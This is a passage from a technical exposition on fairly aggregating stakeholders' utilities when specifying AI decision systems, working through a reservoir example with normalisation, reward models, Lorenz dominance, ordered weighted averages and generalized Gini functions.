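Normalisation also makes the strong assumption that every district has the same amount at stake. District 4's utilities run only from 4 to 6 and district 1's from 1 to 9, yet both ranges become 0 to 1. This is reasonable if the original utilities can't be compared across districts, but if they can, it discards the difference in stakes.

### Physical measures and learned rewards

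A physical quantity, such as a risk of death, has the same zero and the same unit for everyone, so a specification can compare its levels and differences across people without asking about their preferences. But using risk of death treats a one-in-a-million risk to a child as equal to the same risk to a 90-year-old, who has far fewer years to lose. Counting expected years of life lost would distinguish the two cases. Choosing between these measures is a moral decision, and it is harder than calculating either one.

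Income raises a similar problem. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that consumption is an attractive measure because there is hard evidence about it. They also report Sen's objection that people differ in how well they can use goods to do what they want. A person with a disability, for example, may need more income than a neighbour to get around equally well.

Even when people agree on which quantity to measure, they may not agree on how much a difference in it is worth. Rank dominance gives the same results for incomes as for their square roots or logarithms, but Lorenz comparisons and OWAs do not. Morreau and Weymark observe that researchers often code health survey answers from "excellent" to "poor" as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, although 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would be just as valid. With the usual code, one "excellent" and one "poor" answer have the same total as two "good" answers. With the other code, the first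 pair totals 11 and the second 6.

AI developers often estimate preferences with a reward model, which learns to predict which of two outputs a person will choose. A common form, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability of choosing x over y at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r is the learned reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes no prediction, so that person's choices cannot reveal their level relative to anyone else's. The size of the differences depends on consistency. Someone who picks C over A 73 per cent of the time gets a reward gap of about 1, and someone who does so 88 per cent of the time gets a gap of about 2. The second person may care more, or may simply answer more carefully. Training one model on everybody's answers does not solve this, because it produces a single reward for each output and no utility vector to sort.

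To learn utility levels that are comparable between people, we would have to ask respondents to compare different people's situations, such as whether it is better to live in district 1 under A or in district 2 under C. Arrow called the basis for such judgements extended sympathy. The answers could connect the districts' scales, but respondents may disagree, in which case the specification must include a rule for whose answers count.

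### Several goods and different tastes

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, showed that comparing people's goods instead of their utilities fails when their tastes differ. Their transfer principle for several goods requires that moving goods from a richer person to a poorer one not make things worse, but it applies only when the richer person has more of every good both before and after the transfer.

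The following invented example shows the conflict. Household 1 values a unit of water as much as two units of power, and household 2 has the opposite taste. The last column gives each household's score for its own bundle, with 2 points per unit of the good it prefers and 1 per unit of the other.

| Allocation | Household 1 (water, power) | Household 2 (water, power) | Own valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
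| P | 12, 1 | 15, 8 | 25, 31 |
| Q | 13, 4 | 14, 5 | 30, 24 |
| R | 8, 15 | 1, 12 | 31, 25 |
| S | 5, 14 | 4, 13 | 24, 30 |

Under P, household 2 has more of both goods. Moving one unit of water and three of power from household 2 to household 1 produces Q, so Q is at least as good as P. Both households prefer R to Q. Under R, household 1 is richer, and moving three units of water and one of power to household 2 produces S, so S is at least as good as R. But both households prefer P to S, so the ranking is circular.

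This contradiction can arise without any comparison of the two households' satisfaction. Fleurbaey and Trannoy proved that it can occur whenever two people have different preferences, and that rank dominance has the same problem if it compares bundles of goods after swapping them between people. When the total amount of each good is fixed, transfers and the Pareto principle are compatible for two people but not for three or more. Fleurbaey and Trannoy would still compare goods directly where preferences are unknown, or where it would be wrong to act on them, as with poor people's willingness to sell a kidney.

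Another option is to convert each bundle into an equivalent amount of a reference bundle, here equal quantities of water and power. Household 1 finds 12 units of water and 1 of power as good as 8.3 units of each, because both are worth 25 points to it. The four allocations then become (8.3, 10.3), (10, 8), (10.3, 8.3) and (8, 10). After sorting, P and R tie, and both rank-dominate Q and S. This method respects the Pareto principle but violates the transfer principle for goods, since it ranks P above Q.

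*Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments* (Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma, 2002) shows that an anonymous ranking of this sort needs more information about tastes than how people would trade small amounts around their current bundles. It is enough to know which multiple of a fixed reference bundle each person finds as good as their current bundle, though the choice of reference bundle still influences who counts as worse off.

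### Gaining influence by understating utility

All of this assumes that nobody has misreported the utilities. If stakeholders report their own utilities, a rule that favours the worst-off gives them a reason to understate how well off they are.

Suppose the operator picks the policy with the highest minimum utility. On the true numbers that is C, which gives district 3 a utility of 4. District 3 prefers D, which gives it 8, so it subtracts 4 from each of its utilities and reports 2, 1, 0 and 4 for A, B, C and D instead of 6, 5, 4 and 8. C's minimum falls to 0, D's stays at 3, and the operator picks D. District 3's true utility doubles, and districts 1 and 2 each lose two points.

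The same lie can manipulate an OWA with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest rank upwards. With honest reports, C scores 49 and both A and D score 44. When district 3 understates its utilities by 4, D scores 38 and both A and C score 33. This lie doesn't change the ranking by plain sum, because it lowers every total equally, but a district can still gain by exaggerating. If district 3 doubled its numbers, D's total would rise to 29, ahead of A's 28.

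Range normalisation cancels both tricks because it removes each person's origin and unit. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives as one reason for normalising that it stops anyone from outweighing the others by reporting enormous utilities. Stakeholders can still misreport their utilities for policies between their best and worst. D has the highest normalised total when everyone is honest, but district 1 can claim that C is as good as A and D as bad as B. C's total then rises to 2.67 and D's falls to 2.33, so C wins and district 1's true utility rises from 3 to 5.

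This is harder with measured quantities, because a district cannot understate what a water meter records. The district can still exaggerate its need for water, so the operator has to check claims of need separately if the specification uses them.

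## Generalized Lorenz dominance

Rank dominance left A, C and D on the reservoir menu. C and D have the same total utility, but C spreads it more evenly. Ranking C above D for that reason requires a judgement about inequality. Economists usually start with the transfer principle, which Arthur Pigou suggested in 1912 and Hugh Dalton took up in 1920.

Under the principle, moving utility from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, by no more than the gap between them, does not make things worse. Perny and colleagues give the example of (14, 6), where moving 4 points produces (10, 10). Moving more than 8 would leave the two further apart than at the start, so the principle does not cover it.

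Moving exactly 8 swaps the two utilities, giving (6, 14). By the principle, neither the swap nor its reversal makes things worse, so the two vectors are equally good. A series of swaps can produce any rearrangement, so the transfer principle in this form implies anonymity. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The measurement of welfare change*, use a stricter version that allows transfers of at most half the gap and counts each one as a definite improvement. They assume anonymity separately. Adler (2013) points out in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* that, with anonymity, the strict version extends to every transfer that narrows the gap, even if the two people switch ranks.

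### Running totals

To apply the principle to whole policies, add up each sorted vector from the bottom. The Lorenz vector L(x) has as its k-th entry the sum of the k lowest utilities:

Lₖ(x) = x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎.

| Policy | Lowest | Two lowest | Three lowest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 13 | 21 |

One policy generalized-Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. C dominates both B and D, which eliminates them. Rank dominance could not compare B and C. A and C remain because C has higher running totals in the first three columns but A has the larger overall total.

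The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest part of a population. Shares measure only inequality, so (1, 1) and (9, 9) have the same curve. The generalized version uses amounts instead of shares, so (9, 9) dominates (1, 1).

One transfer and one swap turn D into C. D gives the four districts (3, 4, 8, 6). Moving two points from district 3 to district 1 produces (5, 4, 6, 6), and swapping the values of districts 2 and 3 then produces (5, 6, 4, 6), which is C.

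In the sorted vectors, going from A to C takes three points from the best-off district but gives only two to the worst-off, so one point is lost. Adler calls such a transfer leaky. The transfer principle covers only transfers without leaks, so it doesn't cover this one. People who accept the principle can still disagree about how large a leak to tolerate.

### From running totals to transfers

In general, each of one vector's running totals is at least as high as the corresponding total of another exactly when a finite series of admissible transfers and Pareto improvements turns the second vector into the first. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya proved this for vectors with equal totals, where transfers alone are enough. Chong (1976), in *An Induction Theorem for Rearrangements*, extended it to unequal totals.

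Neither kind of step can lower a running total. A Pareto improvement lowers nobody's utility, so it cannot lower the sum of the k lowest. For a transfer, consider any group of k people. If the group contains both parties or neither, its sum stays the same, and if it contains only the recipient, its sum rises. If it contains only the giver, its sum falls, but the giver still has at least as much as the recipient had before, so the new sum is no lower than the old sum of the same group with the recipient in the giver's place. Every group of k therefore has at least as much after the transfer as the poorest group of k had before it.

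Chong proved the other direction by induction on the number of people, and the proof is constructive. Suppose x has running totals at least as high as y's, and let m be the lowest utility in x.

1. If nobody in y has more than m, raising people's utilities is enough to reach x.
2. Otherwise, find two people in neighbouring ranks of y whose utilities lie on either side of m. Move utility from the higher to the lower until the lower has exactly m.
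3. Match that person with the worst-off person in x, set both aside, and repeat with everyone else.

The recipe works because the people who remain still satisfy the condition on running totals. Those ranked below the pair in y have at most m each, which is no more than anyone has in x. Any longer running total includes the pair, so removing the matched people lowers it by m in both x and y. Each round removes one person, so n people need at most n − 1 transfers, followed by a Pareto improvement and some swaps to assign the utilities to the right people.

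B and C illustrate the recipe for unequal totals. B gives the districts (1, 8, 5, 4), and C's sorted utilities are 4, 5, 6 and 6. Districts 4 and 3 already have 4 and 5, so their utilities stay the same. Moving five points from district 2 to district 1 leaves them with 3 and 6, respectively. Raising district 2 to 6 then gives (6, 6, 5, 4), which is a rearrangement of C.

Perny and colleagues note that the theorem makes generalized Lorenz dominance the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and the transfer principle. It includes only the comparisons that follow from these two conditions.

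### Agreement among welfare functions

A specification could compare any two policies by adopting a welfare function, which turns each utility vector into a single score. A welfare function is Schur-concave if an admissible transfer never lowers the score. Since a swap is also an admissible transfer, the score from such a function can't depend on who has which utility. The total, the minimum, the sum of square roots and, for positive utilities, the product are all Schur-concave.

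Anthony Shorrocks (1983) and Nanak Kakwani (1984) independently showed that one distribution generalized-Lorenz-dominates another exactly when every increasing Schur-concave welfare function ranks the first at least as high as the second. Bossert and Dutta trace the result to Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett, who proved it in 1973 for distributions with the same mean.

By the theorem on transfers, if x dominates y, a chain of transfers and Pareto improvements leads from y to x, and no step lowers the score. Conversely, suppose one of x's running totals is lower than the corresponding total for y. That running total is a Schur-concave function, and adding a tiny multiple of the overall total makes it increasing. The resulting function gives x a lower score than y, so not every increasing Schur-concave function scores x at least as high as y.

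C beats D by 720 to 576 on the product, 9.14 to 9.01 on the sum of square roots and 4 to 3 on the minimum, and the two tie on the total. We can tell without calculating these scores that D will not come out ahead on any of them. The functions do not all rank A and C the same way, since A has the higher total and C has the higher minimum.

A specification can therefore forbid D whenever C is available without stating how much inequality matters. *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark, 2007) describes a planner who wants a ranking with widespread support and so keeps only the comparisons on which all admissible functions agree. *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support* (Karsu, Morton and Argyris, 2017) reports that managers who care about both fairness and efficiency can seldom write down a formula for trading one against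 the other. Part of the difficulty is political, because stakeholders may not like to see exactly how much weight their representatives give them.

Also admitting functions that are not sums of individual scores does not change the ranking. Trannoy and Weymark credit Tomić with showing in 1949 that sums of the form g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is increasing and concave, together already give the same ranking as generalized Lorenz dominance. Concave means that each extra point of utility adds no more to the score than the one before.

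That equivalence no longer holds once officials add their own judgements. In an example from Karsu and colleagues, an official prefers (2, 7, 8) to (3, 4, 8), although Lorenz dominance ranks neither above the other. If her welfare function is a sum of individual scores, the third person's 8 adds the same amount to both totals, so she must also prefer (2, 7, 1) to (3, 4, 1). But she might score a vector by adding up the lower utility in every pair of people. This function gives 11 and 10 for the first two vectors but 4 and 5 for the other two, so she would prefer (3, 4, 1) to (2, 7, 1). A specification that extends Lorenz dominance with such judgements must therefore define which kinds of welfare function are allowed.

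### How a large total protects an unequal policy

Michailidis and colleagues compare (8, 0) with (3, 4). The Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither policy dominates the other, although (8, 0) leaves one party with nothing. They regard this as a limitation of Lorenz dominance.

A policy cannot dominate another that has a higher total, however small the difference. For example, (499, 500) does not dominate (1,000, 0), because its total is one point lower. A policy with the highest total on the menu can therefore be dominated only by a policy with the same total. The same is true of the highest minimum.

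When two vectors have the same total, Lorenz dominance can rule out the extremely unequal one. In the earlier example of prizes awarded to two parties, ten decisions could produce (0, 1,023). No available vector Pareto-dominates this one, but (511, 512) Lorenz-dominates it.

Whether (8, 0) should remain an option depends on the rest of the specification. A minimum level of service would exclude it before ranking. Without one, the specification needs a rule for how much total utility to give up to help the worst-off, such as weights attached to the ranks. Karsu and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree even about less extreme pairs, such as (2, 7, 8) and (4, 4, 5), where the more even vector's total is four points lower.

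### Between Lorenz and rank dominance

Some decision-makers will find Lorenz dominance too strict, because it removes D in favour of C at a cost of four points to district 3. Michailidis and colleagues proposed λ-Lorenz dominance, which lets them relax it with a single number λ between 0 and 1. It applies Pareto dominance to a mixture of the sorted vector σ(x) and the Lorenz vector:

λσ(x) + (1 − λ)L(x).

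The k-th entry of this mixture is

x₍ₖ₎ + (1 − λ)(x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₖ₋₁₎).

A policy that falls behind at one rank can make up for it with its accumulated lead at lower ranks, but only the fraction 1 − λ of that lead counts. When λ = 0, the whole lead counts, which is generalized Lorenz dominance. When λ = 1, none of it counts, so the policy must do at least as well as the policy it is compared with at every rank.

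Michailidis and colleagues proved that the undominated sets are nested, so raising λ can add policies but never remove any. Suppose x dominates y at some λ. The accumulated lead of x over y never becomes negative, because at most the fraction 1 − λ of the lead can offset a shortfall. Lowering λ increases this fraction, so x still dominates y.

The same reasoning shows that dominance changes abruptly once λ rises above 0. If two policies have equal totals, any lead that one builds up at lower ranks must vanish by the last rank. For any λ above 0, part of that lead cannot be used to offset losses at higher ranks, so neither policy can dominate the other. Even a tiny positive λ therefore stops C from dominating D. C leads D by two points over the first three ranks, and D is two points ahead at the highest rank, but only 2(1 − λ) of C's lead counts. To dominate D again, C would have to give one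 of its best-off districts another 2λ points. With λ = 0.1, that district would need 6.2 instead of 6.

So a decision-maker who sets λ slightly above 0 no longer treats a pure transfer as an improvement. They make only the weaker judgement that a more even distribution is better if its total is also somewhat larger.

At λ = 1, the comparison is rank dominance, not Pareto dominance, although Michailidis and colleagues describe λ as balancing Lorenz against Pareto optimality. In their example, neither (4, 2) nor (1, 3) Pareto-dominates the other, but after sorting, (2, 4) dominates (1, 3). In the reservoir example, B is Pareto-undominated but is dominated at λ = 1. The nesting theorem guarantees only that the undominated set at λ = 1 lies within the Pareto set. The comparison doesn't depend on identity at any value of λ, so even at λ = 1, one policy can dominate another while leaving a particular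 district worse off.

### Transferring utility instead of income

Economists developed the transfer principle for income. A thousand pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving it from rich to poor tends to raise total well-being. This argument relies on diminishing returns, so it can fail for resources that lack them. Suppose two clinics each need six units of water to open, and one has six and the other two. Splitting the water equally would leave each with four, and the clinic that was open would have to close.

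Utilities are supposed to include such effects already. Closing the clinic would lower one district's utility without raising the other's, so it would not count as a transfer of utility. But utilities also already include diminishing returns, so the argument from income cannot be used again. When two points of utility move from district 3 to district 1, district 1 gains exactly what district 3 loses, and a utilitarian, who cares only about the total, sees no improvement.

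The veil of ignorance does not settle the matter either. Someone with an equal chance of living in any of the four districts expects 5.25 under both C and D, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them. Adler concedes that the veil does not clearly support the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes Lara Buchak's reply that people behind the veil should give extra weight to the worse possibilities. They would then prefer C, but that preference depends on an attitude to risk that many decision theorists reject.

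Prioritarians defend the transfer directly, arguing that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived below them. On this view, two points matter more if they go to a district at 3 than to one at 8 because 3 is a low level, regardless of how other districts are doing.

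Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, so they have a reason to favour a transfer that reduces inequality and leaves the total unchanged. Parfit objected that this view implies that harming the better-off without helping anyone would be an improvement in one respect. Generalized Lorenz dominance never ranks such levelling down as an improvement, because it includes Pareto dominance, but the objection still applies to the egalitarian's reason for accepting it.

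Adler's own defence starts from competing claims. District 3 has a claim to keep its two points, district 1 has a claim to receive them, and the amounts at stake are equal. If a party's level of well-being affects the strength of its claim at all, the worse-off party's claim is stronger. Adler limits the argument to cases where the worse-off party is not responsible for its position, so it would not protect a district that had wasted its own supply. In the later *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler argues that a ranking based only on individual gains and losses satisfies Pareto and anonymity, but says only that it "plausibly" satisfies the transfer principle.

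Utilitarians can answer with a rival principle that, when two people's interests conflict, favors the larger gain and treats equal gains as a tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who combines this principle with anonymity and Pareto must rank outcomes by total utility. The choice between the two principles depends on whether equal gains can differ in moral importance, and there is no neutral way to prove that they can.

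The dispute matters less when a specification uses Lorenz dominance only to discard policies. A dominating policy never has a lower total, so a utilitarian loses nothing when C replaces D. The prioritarian has a stronger complaint, that the criterion leaves too many choices undecided. Parfit's case for priority rests on an example by Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to the city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb that suits the healthy child better. Parfit gives the healthy and the sick child utilities of (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb. The Lorenz vectors are (10, 30) and (9, 34), so neither option dominates the other.

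Only people who value a high maximum for its own sake have real reason to object to discarding D. Someone who wants at least one district to reach 8, perhaps to show what good service looks like, would choose D over C, and no increasing Schur-concave function can represent that preference.

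## Ordered weighted averages

Lorenz dominance removed B and D from the reservoir menu but could not rank A against C. To choose between those two, a specification has to settle how much a gain at one rank counts against a loss at another. An ordered weighted average (OWA) does this with a list of weights. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight for its rank, and adds up the results:

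w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎.

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. They are assigned to ranks rather than to particular people, so swapping two districts' utilities doesn't change the score. Making a hospital count for more than a golf course therefore requires a different method. Because each policy gets a single score, any two policies are either ranked or tied.

*On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) introduced the OWA for choices that involve several criteria. It lies between a strict "and", which requires an option to satisfy every criterion, and a lenient "or", which requires only one. Economists studying inequality had already arrived at the same formula. An OWA whose weights are positive and fall from each rank to the next is a generalized Gini function, a name that goes back to *Generalized gini inequality indices*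 (Weymark, 1981).

Familiar rules are special cases, as the scores for the four reservoir policies show.

| Rule | Weights, lowest rank first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Steeply falling weights | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
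| Nearly equal weights | 0.26, 0.255, 0.245, 0.24 | 5.425 | 4.425 | 5.225 | 5.19 |

C wins with the steeply falling weights and A with the nearly equal ones, although both lists favour the worse-off.

Some OWAs, such as the median, violate the transfer principle. The utilities (1, 5, 6) have a median of 5, but moving two points from the second person to the first gives (3, 3, 6), whose median is 3.

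Leximin, which compares the lowest utilities and moves up a rank only to break ties, is a limit of OWAs. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights that shrink by a factor of 12 from each rank to the next reproduce it exactly, because one point at any rank then outweighs ten points at all higher ranks combined. On a continuous scale, no fixed list of weights reproduces leximin. If the higher ranks have any weight, a gain there outweighs a small enough loss at the bottom, and if they have none, the OWA cannot break ties.

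### Weights on running totals

Each sorted utility is the difference between two neighbouring running totals, x₍ₖ₎ = Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁, with L₀ = 0. If we substitute this into the OWA, Lₖ appears once with weight wₖ and once, from the next rank up, with weight −wₖ₊₁. Collecting terms gives

(w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Lₙ₋₁ + wₙLₙ.

An OWA is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of the Lorenz vector. With the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, every coefficient in this sum is 0.1. A's score is 0.1 × (2 + 7 + 13 + 22) = 4.4, and C's is 0.1 × (4 + 9 + 15 + 21) = 4.9.

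If the weights are positive and decrease from each rank to the next, all the coefficients are positive, so a policy that Lorenz-dominates another always scores higher. If the weight at some rank is smaller than the weight at the next higher rank, a small transfer from the higher rank to the lower one reduces the score.

If x does not Lorenz-dominate y, then for some k, the k worst-off people have a lower total under x than under y. Weights of 1/k on the k lowest ranks and 0 on the rest therefore give x the lower score. A small enough adjustment makes these weights positive and decreasing while still giving x the lower score. So x Lorenz-dominates y exactly when every generalized Gini function scores x above y. Requiring agreement among all increasing Schur-concave functions, a much larger family, gives the same ranking.

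A generalized Gini function never picks a Lorenz-dominated policy, but there may be undominated policies that it cannot pick with any weights. Suppose three policies give two people (0, 10), (1, 8) and (4, 4). None of them Lorenz-dominates another. (1, 8) beats (0, 10) only if w₁ is more than twice w₂, and it beats (4, 4) only if w₁ is less than four-thirds of w₂. No weights meet both conditions, so the function never picks (1, 8).

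The gap disappears if the system may randomise and policies are judged by each person's average utility. Choosing (0, 10) three times in four and (4, 4) otherwise gives averages of (1, 8.5), which dominates (1, 8). *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) proves the general result for recommender systems that randomise the order in which they show items to users. In these systems, every Lorenz-undominated policy has the highest score for some list of weights that never rise from one rank to the next. The paper also explains that maximising sums of powers or logarithms of utilities cannot, in general, produce every undominated policy.

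### Choosing the weights

A is three points ahead of C at the highest rank and two behind at the lowest, so A wins if 3w₄ is greater than 2w₁, that is, if the best-off rank has more than two-thirds of the weight of the worst-off rank. The ratio w₄/w₁ is 0.25 for the steep weights in the table, so C wins, and 0.92 for the nearly equal ones, so A wins.

This suggests eliciting weights by asking an official how many points the best-off district may lose for each point the worst-off district gains. If the answer is two, then w₁ = 2w₄ and C wins. Three such answers about different pairs of ranks can determine all four weights, but a thousand stakeholders would require 999 answers. The answers may also fit no OWA, because rank weights cannot express an aversion to inequality that grows as the gap widens, which Roberts wanted to allow.

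Large populations call for a formula. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, proposed a family now known as the S-Ginis, in which one number δ, at least 1, sets every weight:

wₖ = ((n − k + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − k)/n)^δ.

When δ is 1, the weights are equal, and as δ grows, the score approaches the minimum utility. For whole-number values of δ, the score is the expected lowest utility among δ stakeholders drawn at random with replacement. In the reservoir example, A scores highest for δ up to about 1.19, and C scores highest above that.

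With δ = 2, the four weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the score equals the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between the utilities of two randomly drawn stakeholders, divided by twice the mean. It is 0.25 for A and 0.083 for C, so A scores 5.5 × 0.75 = 4.125 and C scores 4.81. Do and Usunier warn against minimising the Gini coefficient alone, because it can be low when everyone is badly off.

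Another approach is to weight the running totals directly. Do and Usunier give weight ω to the total for a chosen worst-off fraction of users, such as the lowest tenth, and 1 − ω to everyone's total. An official can understand that choice without thinking about ranks. If the reservoir operator chose the worst-off half, A would score 7ω + 22(1 − ω) and C would score 9ω + 21(1 − ω), so C would score higher whenever ω exceeded one-third.

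A specification can also restrict the weights without fixing them. *Robust Inequality Comparisons* (Aaberge and Mogstad, 2010) does this for income distributions whose Lorenz curves cross, based on where in the distribution a transfer matters most. Its criteria apply directly to utility vectors with equal totals.

Starting from the vector (2, 4, 6, 8), moving one point from the second-lowest person to the lowest gives (3, 3, 6, 8), and moving one point from the highest to the second-highest gives (2, 4, 7, 7). Neither result Lorenz-dominates the other, since their Lorenz vectors are (3, 6, 12, 20) and (2, 6, 13, 20). "Upward" second-degree dominance adds up the Lorenz entries again from the bottom and ranks (3, 3, 6, 8) higher. "Downward" dominance adds them up from the top and ranks (2, 4, 7, 7) higher.

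The upward criterion keeps a comparison only if it holds under every OWA whose weights fall faster at low ranks than at high ones. The downward criterion does the same for weights that fall faster at high ranks. Weights that fall in equal steps, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, give both vectors 4.1. The Gini coefficient is neutral in the same way. Aaberge and Mogstad show that if two distributions have equal Gini coefficients and one dominates upward, the other dominates downward.

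### Repeating the Lorenz step

In *Infinite Order Lorenz Dominance for Fair Multiagent Optimization*, Golden and Perny (2010) obtained a complete ranking without asking anyone for weights. When Lorenz dominance leaves two options unranked, they treat the Lorenz vectors as new outcomes, sort them, and take running totals again. They repeat this until one option is ahead at every position.

The theorem is stated for costs, where lower is better and the running totals start from the largest cost. We can convert the reservoir utilities to costs by subtracting each from the upper limit of 10.

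| Stage | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, largest first | 8, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 4, 4 |
| First running totals | 8, 13, 17, 18 | 6, 11, 15, 19 |
| Second running totals | 18, 35, 48, 56 | 19, 34, 45, 51 |
| Third running totals | 56, 104, 139, 157 | 51, 96, 130, 149 |

After three rounds, C has the lower total in every column. Its totals stay lower in all later rounds because they are sums of smaller numbers.

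Golden and Perny proved that endless repetition gives the same ranking as a single OWA, in which the weight on the k-th largest cost is proportional to

sin((n + 1 − k)π / (2n + 1)).

The sines are the entries of an eigenvector. Each round multiplies the sorted costs by the same matrix of zeros and ones, so after many rounds the difference between two options lines up with that matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most.

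The result carries over to utilities because the stakeholder with the k-th largest cost has the k-th lowest utility. The weighted sum of costs is a constant minus the weighted sum of utilities, so minimising one maximises the other with the same weights. For four districts, the weights are about 0.347, 0.305, 0.227 and 0.121 once scaled to sum to 1. With these weights, C scores 5.00 and A scores 4.67.

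These weights aren't a neutral default, because they depend on having started from costs. If we repeat the Lorenz step on utilities instead, the limit is leximin. Running totals of non-negative utilities already rise from left to right, so sorting never reverses them, and the lowest utility eventually outweighs all the others combined. Costs are sorted from the largest, which reverses the running totals in every round.

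The two versions can give different rankings. The sine weights fall faster at high ranks, so they give (2, 4, 7, 7) a score of 4.35 and (3, 3, 6, 8) a score of 4.28, whereas leximin ranks (3, 3, 6, 8) higher. Someone who uses the sine weights therefore cares more about evening out the two best-off districts than the two worst-off. Few people who want to protect the worst-off would choose that deliberately, so the theorem is a poor reason for adopting these weights.

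### When an unaffected person changes the verdict

The main objection to rank weights is that someone with nothing at stake can change the result. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two people could get either (4, 4) or (2, 9), while a third person's utility is the same either way.

| Third person's utility | Score with (4, 4) | Score with (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

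Moving from (4, 4) to (2, 9) takes two points from one person and gives the other five. When a third person has 0, these two occupy the upper ranks, where the loser's points count three times as much as the winner's, so the loss outweighs the gain. When the third person has 10, the two occupy the lower ranks, where the loser's points count twice as much, so the gain outweighs the loss.

A ranking is separable if people whose utility is the same under two policies cannot affect how those policies compare. The sum of utilities is separable, and so is the sum of any function of each person's utility, such as its square root. With three or more people, an OWA with positive weights is separable only if all its weights are equal. In the three-person case, the person whose utility is unchanged could be at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. That position determines which weights the other two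 people get, and separability requires the ratio of those weights to be the same in all three cases.

OWAs satisfy a weaker condition called comonotonic independence. Two vectors are comonotonic if nobody is above someone in one vector and below them in the other. Each person then gets the same weight in both vectors, so the OWA behaves like an ordinary weighted sum. Adding the same amounts to both vectors cannot change which is better, provided the order of people stays the same. In the example, raising the third person from 0 to 2 leaves the lead of (4, 4) at 0.1. The lead starts to change only when the third person overtakes somebody, and (2, 9) goes ahead once the third person has more than 7.5.

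A complete, transitive, continuous and anonymous ranking that satisfies this condition must be linear on sorted vectors, because any two sorted vectors are comonotonic. If it also respects Pareto dominance, it is an OWA with positive weights.

Lorenz dominance itself is separable, meaning that an unaffected person cannot change whether one policy dominates another. One policy Lorenz-dominates another when every sum of increasing, concave individual scores is at least as high for the first as for the second, and an unaffected person adds the same amount to both sums. The problem arises only for pairs that Lorenz dominance does not rank, such as (4, 4) and (2, 9). A specification can avoid it by using sorting only to discard dominated policies.

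Adding up the square roots of utilities gives a complete ranking that bystanders don't affect, but the ranking then depends on where zero is. On the original numbers, (2, 9) scores 4.41 and (4, 4) scores 4. If we measure everyone's utility from 2 instead of 0, the vectors become (0, 7) and (2, 2), which score 2.65 and 2.83, so the order reverses. This can't happen with an OWA, because subtracting 2 from every utility lowers every score by 2. With three or more people, no continuous, anonymous and complete ranking that respects Pareto dominance and counts every transfer as a strict improvement can be both separable and independent of the common zero and unit. The specification must therefore either state what zero means or let bystanders affect the ranking.

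Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, report that generalized Gini functions violate an independence axiom. Their axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each person's values under them, unlike the usual independence axiom. In their counterexample, one policy gives two people values of (1/2, 1/2) and another gives (3/4, 3/8). Multiplying the second person's values by four changes these to (1/2, 2) and (3/4, 3/2) but leaves the ratios unchanged. With weights of 0.75 on the lower value and 0.25 on the higher, the first policy scores 0.5 against 0.47 before the change and 0.88 against 0.94 after it, so the ranking reverses.

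The plain sum also fails this test. Only the Nash product, which needs no common unit, satisfies all four of Mandal and Gan's axioms. Once the specification has put utilities on a common scale, a fourfold increase in someone's utility is a real change in their welfare, so the ranking should be allowed to change.

### Rank-weighted utilitarianism

Philosophers who apply generalized Gini functions to well-being call the resulting view rank-weighted utilitarianism. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) derives it from her view that people behind the veil of ignorance should give extra weight to the worse possibilities. This places her between Rawls, who favoured maximising the minimum, and the economist John Harsanyi, who favoured maximising the mean. Harsanyi reached the mean by giving people behind the veil an equal chance of being anyone and having them maximise expected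 utility.

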